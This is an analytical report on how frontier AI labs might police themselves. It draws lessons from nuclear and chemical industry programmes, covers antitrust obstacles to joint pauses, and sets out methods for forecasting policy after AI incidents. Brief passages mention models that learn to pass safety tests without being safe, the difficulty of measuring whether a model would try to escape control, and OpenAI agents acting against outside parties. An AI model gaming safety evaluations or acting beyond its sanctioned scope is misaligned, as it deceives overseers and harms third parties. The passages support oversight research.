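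Under an older agreement, Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it cut nothing. The terms had improved within weeks, by the time of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic could then only redact, and METR could reveal whether it had done so. METR again agreed that the risk had been low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

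Even with better access, assessors would still need a way to judge what they find. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A company may also have trained its models to do well on the tests it reports. Unlike an accountant, who can compare a firm's books with an established standard, METR mostly has to offer its judgement. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish much more of the underlying evidence.

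How long the arrangements last also matters. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Researchers who find security flaws normally wait a short time before publishing them, because publishing too early could help an attacker. But a long delay would let a company release a model before its customers had heard about the problem.

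### How the nuclear operators policed one another

Two older industries set up their own safety programmes after a disaster at one company, and the programmes worked very differently. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation and probably killed nobody, but operators everywhere feared that another one would end the industry. By December they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, which describes how the operators saw their position.

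INPO sends a team of perhaps 15 or 20 people to each plant for about two weeks, usually every year or two. Some are INPO staff, and others work at competing companies' plants, so they know where a colleague might hide a problem. They check equipment and watch people work. From the mid-1980s INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It kept the grades from the public but showed them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to face other executives whose businesses that plant endangered.

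Low grades also cost operators money, because their mutual insurance company requires them to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. American law also ties operators together financially by requiring the owners of all the other reactors to contribute if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers.

INPO's pressure on plants was backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could shut them down. Rees compared the NRC to a gorilla in the closet. In March 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's managers for years without getting them to change. During the shutdown, INPO's president told the directors of the company that owned the plant that its leadership was at fault, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure became effective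 only after the company could no longer run its reactors.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. The two together still didn't catch everything. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of metal to hold in the pressure.

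### What Responsible Care did about pollution

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which followed the Bhopal disaster, used much gentler methods. Members of the trade association had to adopt its codes and report on their own progress. In the 1990s the association did not require outside inspections, and it does not seem to have expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, examined the programme's results using official records of toxic releases from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996. The plants belonged to about 1,500 companies, about 130 of which took part in the programme. King and Lenox weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

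King and Lenox found that companies that joined the programme tended to be dirtier than their peers to begin with, and that after it started they improved more slowly than companies outside it. A member could therefore cut its pollution and still get worse relative to its peers. Suppose similar plants release 100 tonnes a year on average and one member's plant releases 120. If the average then falls to 80 and the member's plant falls to 100, the plant has cut its pollution by a sixth but gone from 20% above the average to 25% above it.

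Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme reduced accidents. In a separate study, they concluded that it raised plants' toxic air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Both results can be true. An explosion damages the whole industry's reputation, so members had a reason to help prevent explosions at one another's plants, but a steady release of chemicals rarely makes the news. If AI developers behave the same way, they may guard well against another Hugging Face incident and do less about dangers that don't make the news, such as models that have learned to do well on safety tests without being safe.

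Both programmes still exist, so survival is a poor test of whether self-regulation works. The chemical association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, after studies like King and Lenox's damaged the programme's credibility.

### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

| | Nuclear operators | Chemical companies in the 1990s | AI developers in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
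| Inspectors | Teams that include staff from other operators | Mostly the companies themselves | Outside assessors, on terms each lab sets |
| Who could compare the firms | Their chief executives | The trade association, from members' own reports | Nobody, as there is no common rating |
| Penalty for poor results | Dearer insurance and pressure from peers | Almost none | Mainly bad publicity |
| Regulator behind the programme | The NRC, which could close a plant | None that enforced the codes | Some European powers, but no dedicated American agency |
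| Competition for customers | Little | Strong | Strong |

AI developers have one advantage over both older industries because there are so few of them. Six chief executives can keep track of one another more easily than the heads of several dozen utilities could, and their companies now share a collective reputation to some degree. But the last row of the table may matter most. American utilities mostly had local monopolies in the 1980s, so an operator in Ohio lost nothing by showing its procedures to one from Georgia. A lab's training methods, by contrast, are a large part of what it sells. Anthropic says it uses outside evaluators partly because some of the information is commercially sensitive, and it is very unlikely to show that information to a team from OpenAI.

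An assessor that works inside several labs could do some of what INPO's visiting teams do without passing secrets between rivals. METR is the obvious candidate, since it now has people at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. It had tried something similar before the July incident. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR wrote each company a confidential report, then a public one containing only what the companies had approved. It would come much closer to INPO's method if it also graded the companies on a common scale and showed the grades to all their chief executives, but no developer has agreed to that.

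The accord calls for each company to hire its own auditor. If six auditors use six different methods, their results will be hard to compare, and a company that dislikes its auditor can look for a more lenient one.

Insurance could supply the missing financial penalty, but most insurers have so far preferred to exclude AI risks rather than price them. The United States, at least, also lacks a regulator that plays the NRC's role for AI. The government showed in June that it could force Anthropic to withdraw models. But a nuclear operator that ran its reactors well could expect the NRC to leave it alone, whereas no AI developer knows what record would protect it from export controls. Because the threat of those controls has no clear connection with safety, it gives developers little reason to become safer.

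INPO took years to gain its influence. A year after Three Mile Island, it had a new office in Atlanta and little effect on weak plants. Responsible Care would probably have looked more impressive at that stage because it had detailed written codes early on. Any assessment of the AI labs' programmes in July 2027 should therefore give more weight to who inspects and what happens after a bad result than to how much the companies have published about their principles.

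### Whether antitrust law stands in the way

Kahn reports that Anthropic called in the summer for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" that would let labs slow down together. It specified "lawful" because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If three bakeries agree to bake less bread, prices rise and customers suffer. Three labs that agree to delay their next models are also agreeing to supply less, whatever their reason.

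Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, examines a scheme in which a lab that finds a dangerous ability in a model tells its rivals, and all of them stop developing such models until they have adequate safeguards. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause might fall into either group. Felstead thinks it could be the most useful safety measure available, but warns that a court could easily see it as a restriction of output.

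Antitrust law can discourage cooperation that would be legal. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already on sale, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators. A successful private plaintiff can collect three times its losses, so if a pause cost customers $100 million, the labs could owe them $300 million.

Felstead proposes several remedies. An existing law on joint research limits such claims to the actual loss, $100 million in this example, and guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason. The law excludes agreements to restrict output, but Congress could add a narrow exception for pauses triggered by a specific danger, with a time limit and outside review. The antitrust agencies could also restore the guidance on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, now the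 FTC's chairman, voted against withdrawing it, so he may be willing to replace it. A cautious lab could ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan in advance.

Sceptics suspect that the labs want an antitrust exemption for reasons other than safety. Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse, and leading companies that could lawfully agree on when to release their models might start to coordinate on other matters too. Felstead does not want to exempt the labs from antitrust scrutiny, and a public trigger with a deadline would be harder to abuse than a general exemption. Congress could also avoid the problem by ordering a pause, since companies that obey a law have not conspired. Even without Congress, a lab may pause alone and see whether others follow, as Irving proposes, because copying a competitor is not an agreement.

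Most of what INPO does would raise fewer difficulties, because sharing accident reports, inspecting one another and agreeing on standards do not by themselves reduce what companies sell. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, could already do some of this. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the members agreed in March 2025 to share safety information but have revealed very little about how they do it. Over the next year and a half, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had incidents in which a testing arrangement left a model online by mistake, so either nobody had passed on a warning or the warning did not help.

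Punishing a member would be riskier. If the large labs agreed to deny a careless competitor customers or computing power, the competitor could accuse them of an illegal boycott, particularly if it were small and the large labs had written the standards. The nuclear operators in INPO could press a weak member hard partly because they weren't competing for its customers.

The present administration helped bring about the accord, so it is unlikely to sue the signatories for meeting to discuss safety. Their customers and state attorneys general can still bring antitrust cases of their own, and generally have four years to do so. The signatories could therefore still be defending a pause agreed in 2027 after a different president takes office.

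## How to put probabilities on the outcomes

A forecast that the signatories of the White House accord "may" keep their promises, or that rivals "may" agree on a pause, is consistent with any outcome. People can only check a forecast if it has a date, a test and a probability. A forecast about the aftermath of a safety failure also needs to be conditional on the failure, which might not happen.

### Questions that can be scored

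In the questions below, the incident must happen during 2027 and the outcome by 31 December 2028. If the incident doesn't happen, the question isn't scored.

| Outcome | If this happens in 2027 | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A binding national law | One developer's model causes at least ten deaths or $1 billion in losses | The United States enacts a law that sets enforceable safety duties for AI developers |
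| Higher concentration | A developer withdraws its main model for at least 30 days after a safety failure | The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for model sales in the last quarter of 2028 is more than 100 points above its level in the quarter before the failure |
| A looser safety policy | OpenAI or Anthropic stops training its largest model for at least 30 days after a safety failure | Google then publishes a Frontier Safety Framework that drops a safeguard or weakens one |
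| A shared audit practice | A developer's agents break into another company, with no deaths and losses under $100 million | At least four of the accord's six signatories have published an outside auditor's findings on a model they had not yet released |

The writer still has to settle some details in advance, such as who supplies the sales figures and who judges whether Google has weakened a safeguard. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* is a good model for the first question. It counted only laws that explicitly mentioned AI and created binding requirements, and excluded executive orders, research funding and general technology laws. By contrast, Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asked whether the policy response would be "insufficient", which two reasonable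 judges could answer differently. Its 22 forecasters gave an insufficient response a 69% chance.

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives a new law a 20% chance of passing scores 0.64 if it passes and 0.04 if it doesn't. Lower is better, but one score shows very little, because sensible 20% forecasts should score badly one time in five.

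Some questions are also more useful to ask than others. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records) and used the interviews to write 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. A question rated highly if its answer was uncertain and would change that estimate.

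Of the questions compared with popular ones from forecasting websites, the highest rated combined large-scale deaths from AI with an ineffective response. It earned 6.3% of the maximum rating, while a popular question about limits on computing power earned 0.13%. Eight people are too few to settle the ranking, but the result supports asking about the response to a disaster as well as the disaster itself.

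### What the precedents can support

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the one being forecast that their outcomes give a starting probability. For the question about a new law, the class could be the failures in the table below. The laws are American except in the case of Mt. Gox.

| Failure | When the harm became widely known | First national law aimed at the problem | Within a year? |
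|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | October 1937 | June 1938 | Yes |
| Thalidomide | July 1962 | October 1962 | Yes |
| Three Mile Island | March 1979 | June 1980 | No |
| Bhopal | December 1984 | October 1986 | No |
| L-tryptophan | November 1989 | None within two years | No |
| Vioxx | September 2004 | September 2007 | No |
| Mt. Gox (Japan) | February 2014 | May 2016 | No |
| Volkswagen | September 2015 | None within two years | No |
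| FTX | November 2022 | None within two years | No |
| Cruise | October 2023 | None within two years | No |
| CrowdStrike | July 2024 | None within two years | No |

Two of the eleven led to a law within a year, which is 18%. With so few cases, forecasters often use Laplace's rule of succession instead. If an event has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance of it happening next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which amounts to adding one imaginary case in which the event happened and one in which it didn't. Here it gives 3/13, or 23%. The rule assumes that the forecaster considered every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely before looking at any cases. On that assumption, the true rate is still very uncertain after eleven cases, with a 90% chance of lying between about 7% and 44%.

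The choice of cases matters just as much. Five of the failures involved software or digital money (Mt. Gox, Volkswagen, FTX, Cruise and CrowdStrike). None led to a law within a year, so Laplace's rule gives 1/7, or 14%. Another five involved products or chemicals that killed or badly injured members of the public. Two of those led to a law within a year, which gives 3/7, or 43%. Allowing two years instead of one adds Three Mile Island and Bhopal to the cases that led to a law and raises the estimate for the whole table from 23% to 38%. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) handles the choice of cases by trying several classes for the risk from AI and listing reasons to doubt each comparison, which is better than defending a single class.

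The table is also biased, because disasters that changed nothing are easy to forget. If it is missing ten similar failures that didn't lead to a law, then two of 21 led to one, and Laplace's rule gives 13%. If it is missing twenty, the rule gives 9%. Nobody knows how many are missing, but adding them can only lower the estimate.

The past can also mislead in the other direction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. None of the failures in the table involved a product that acted on its own against strangers, as OpenAI's agents did.

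Carpenter and colleagues suggest that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters then independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. For a 2024 survey, the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. Detailed scenarios can reveal overlooked dangers. They can also reduce exaggerated fears, because writing out every step may show that a scenario is implausible.

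There is even less historical evidence for the other outcomes. Competitors set up a shared precaution within a year of Three Mile Island and of FTX's collapse, but took several years after Bhopal. With two successes in three cases, Laplace's rule gives a 60% chance of a shared precaution within a year, but this estimate is extremely uncertain. Few of these industries have comparable sales figures from before and after the failure, so anyone forecasting market concentration has to rely more on reasoning about which firm fails and where its customers would go.

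### A new law as a chain of steps

A forecaster can also break an outcome into steps, estimate the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those chances. The table uses illustrative inputs to estimate the chance of an American law within a year of an incident. "Modest" means losses below $100 million, "severe" means losses above $1 billion, and "visible victims" means members of the public whose deaths or injuries are plainly due to the model.

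| Step | Modest, no visible victims | Severe, no visible victims | Modest, visible victims | Severe, visible victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The incident stays in the national news for a month | 60% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Congressional leaders then allow votes on a binding bill | 20% | 35% | 45% | 65% |
| Both chambers pass it | 50% | 55% | 65% | 75% |
| The president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% |
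| **Chance of a law** | **2%** | **8%** | **16%** | **35%** |

With these inputs, visible victims matter more than severity. They raise the chance of a law from 2% to 16%, while greater losses alone raise it to 8%. This result follows from the numbers chosen, which were picked because Congress acted much faster over thalidomide, whose victims were unmistakable, than over Vioxx. Someone who thinks legislators care more about money could reverse the two middle columns.

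The decision to allow votes is the most important step. In the first column, changing that step alone from 20% to 45%, its value with visible victims, raises the chance of a law from 2.4% to 5.4%. Changing any other single step to its value with visible victims raises the chance to no more than 3.6%. More publicity therefore adds little if House and Senate leaders still refuse to schedule a vote, as House leaders did in September 2026.

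Chains like this tend to underestimate the probability of an outcome. If every input in the first column were ten percentage points higher, the result would be 6.3%, more than two and a half times as large. A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. The drug safety law that followed Vioxx passed as part of a bill that Congress could hardly reject, and AI rules could pass the same way. Adding a 5% chance of that would triple the first column's total to about 7%.

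The chain's 2% is lower than the reference class's 23% partly because the chain accounts for a president who opposes regulation, while the precedents come from many administrations. A forecaster has good reason to stay closer to 2% after an incident like July's. The 23% becomes more relevant if the next incident hurts people or happens under a different president.

### Forecasts of serious AI incidents

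Forecasters disagree a good deal about how likely a serious incident is. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel for the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. The experts also thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies a probability of about 31% by then.

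Forecasters on Metaculus, who don't bet money, were more pessimistic in October 2025. They gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction before 2032 would cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a 40% chance that one would cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage. The second event is much worse than the one the expert panel considered, yet the forecasters gave it a higher probability before 2032 than the panel's answers implied for the milder event by 2035. At about the same time, Manifold's play-money market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* stood at 25% for the end of 2026 and 71% for the end of 2030. It counted each death as $10 million of damage.

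Some expert estimates are hard to reconcile with each other. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of avoiding all of them would be at most 0.9¹⁸, or 15%. The risks surely overlap, and the clause about intangible harm is broad, but people also tend to overestimate the probability of dangers when they consider them one at a time.

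### Forecasts of new rules, and how they turned out

Four platforms have put probabilities on American AI rules in 2026. Two of them, Kalshi and Polymarket, take bets in real money. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* gives Kalshi's price. Miller's *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027* (2026) and ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* give Polymarket's. The other two probabilities come from Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* and Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which had 820 forecasters.

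| Date in 2026 | Platform | What had to happen by the end of the year | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Kalshi | A law restricts how companies make, use or trade language models | 32% |
| 30 May | Polymarket | An AI safety bill becomes law | 13% |
| Early June | Polymarket | The same | 9% |
| June | Manifold | A law or binding rule covers models as capable as Claude Mythos 5 | 35% |
| Late July | Metaculus | An AI safety law or executive order takes effect | 21% |

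The figures differ partly because the questions have different criteria. Kalshi would count a law that only barred Americans from using foreign models, while Polymarket required a safety bill. None of the main AI bills in Congress had become law by early December, so the questions that require a statute will probably resolve to No.

A forecast question's wording also determines which events count. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. The June order against Anthropic, the most forceful American action of the year, came two days after the survey closed but did not count because the two models it covered were already on sale. Orrery's *US Government removes public access to another major AI model in 2026?* shows a Polymarket question about withdrawals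 instead, priced at 44% on 4 July.

The forecasts for 2025 that have resolved were mostly accurate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd gave a final probability of 1% to a law regulating AI by the end of that year, and there was none. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that Polymarket's similar question also resolved to No. But anyone who always predicts that Congress will do nothing gets excellent scores until the year it acts, so these results are little evidence of whether forecasters would recognise that year in advance.

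An older set of forecasts has a more mixed record. In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop with about 20 forecasters and experts. On average, five or six of them answered each question. They gave a 10% chance that by 2025 the United States would limit the computing power used to train AI, or 30% if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first. The United States set no such limit. The forecasters also gave only a 15% chance that by 2026 the government would require companies to report large training runs. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023 without a catastrophe first, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

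The workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that prompted a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. Officials make such statements readily, so a forecast of 30% after "a catastrophe" may have described the response to something quite small.

In one of the workshop's scenarios, terrorists use an AI model in 2026 to blackmail politicians in several countries, mixing real secrets with convincing fakes. The scandal leads to resignations, suicides and an assassination, and governments then agree to a treaty that bans the largest training runs. Lawmakers may act fastest when they are the victims themselves. But the treaty also depends on China being at least five years behind, and by 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind. Negotiating a treaty after an equally bad real incident would therefore be much harder.

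Forecasts of how a failure would affect developers' market shares are scarcer. The nearest substitute is the price of bets on a company's value. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* examined these bets after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Traders' estimate of Anthropic's value when it went public fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. The government caused that drop, not a safety failure, but a forecaster who relied on the first day's price would have overestimated the lasting damage.

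### Why a conditional forecast does not show cause

A conditional forecast compares worlds in which an incident happens with worlds in which it doesn't, and those worlds may differ in other ways. The workshop's 30% and 10% therefore don't show that a catastrophe would triple the chance of limits on computing power. Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives an example from 2022, when forecasters put the chance of a nuclear launch that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. The zone might have led to war, or declaring it might only have shown that NATO's leaders were aggressive enough to start a war in some other way.

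Fast AI progress could have the same effect on forecasts about laws. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely, and that an incident never changes the chance of a law. With fast progress, the chance of an incident is 80% and the chance of a law is 40%. With slow progress, the chances are 20% and 5%. Most incidents then happen when progress is fast, and laws are more likely then anyway. A perfectly accurate forecaster would give a law a 33% chance after an incident and 12% without one, which is close to the workshop's result even though the incident has no effect.

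Causation can also run in the other direction. A law that makes developers report their failures would reveal more incidents, so years with a new law would also have more known incidents. All the example questions should require the incident to come before the law, which removes this problem but not the one about fast progress.

Random assignment would solve both problems, but causing AI disasters at random would be unethical. Forecasters could instead ask separate questions for fast and slow progress, though Dynomight doubts that people can identify and measure every such influence. Comparing disasters with near misses might be more informative. If only chance determined whether an AI agent reached a hospital's live records or a harmless copy, the difference in how governments responded would be better evidence of the effect of the harm itself.

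An insurer that only wants to know how likely new rules are can use the 33% figure without adjusting it. The same figure would mislead someone deciding whether to prevent small incidents, because in this example preventing them would not make a law less likely.
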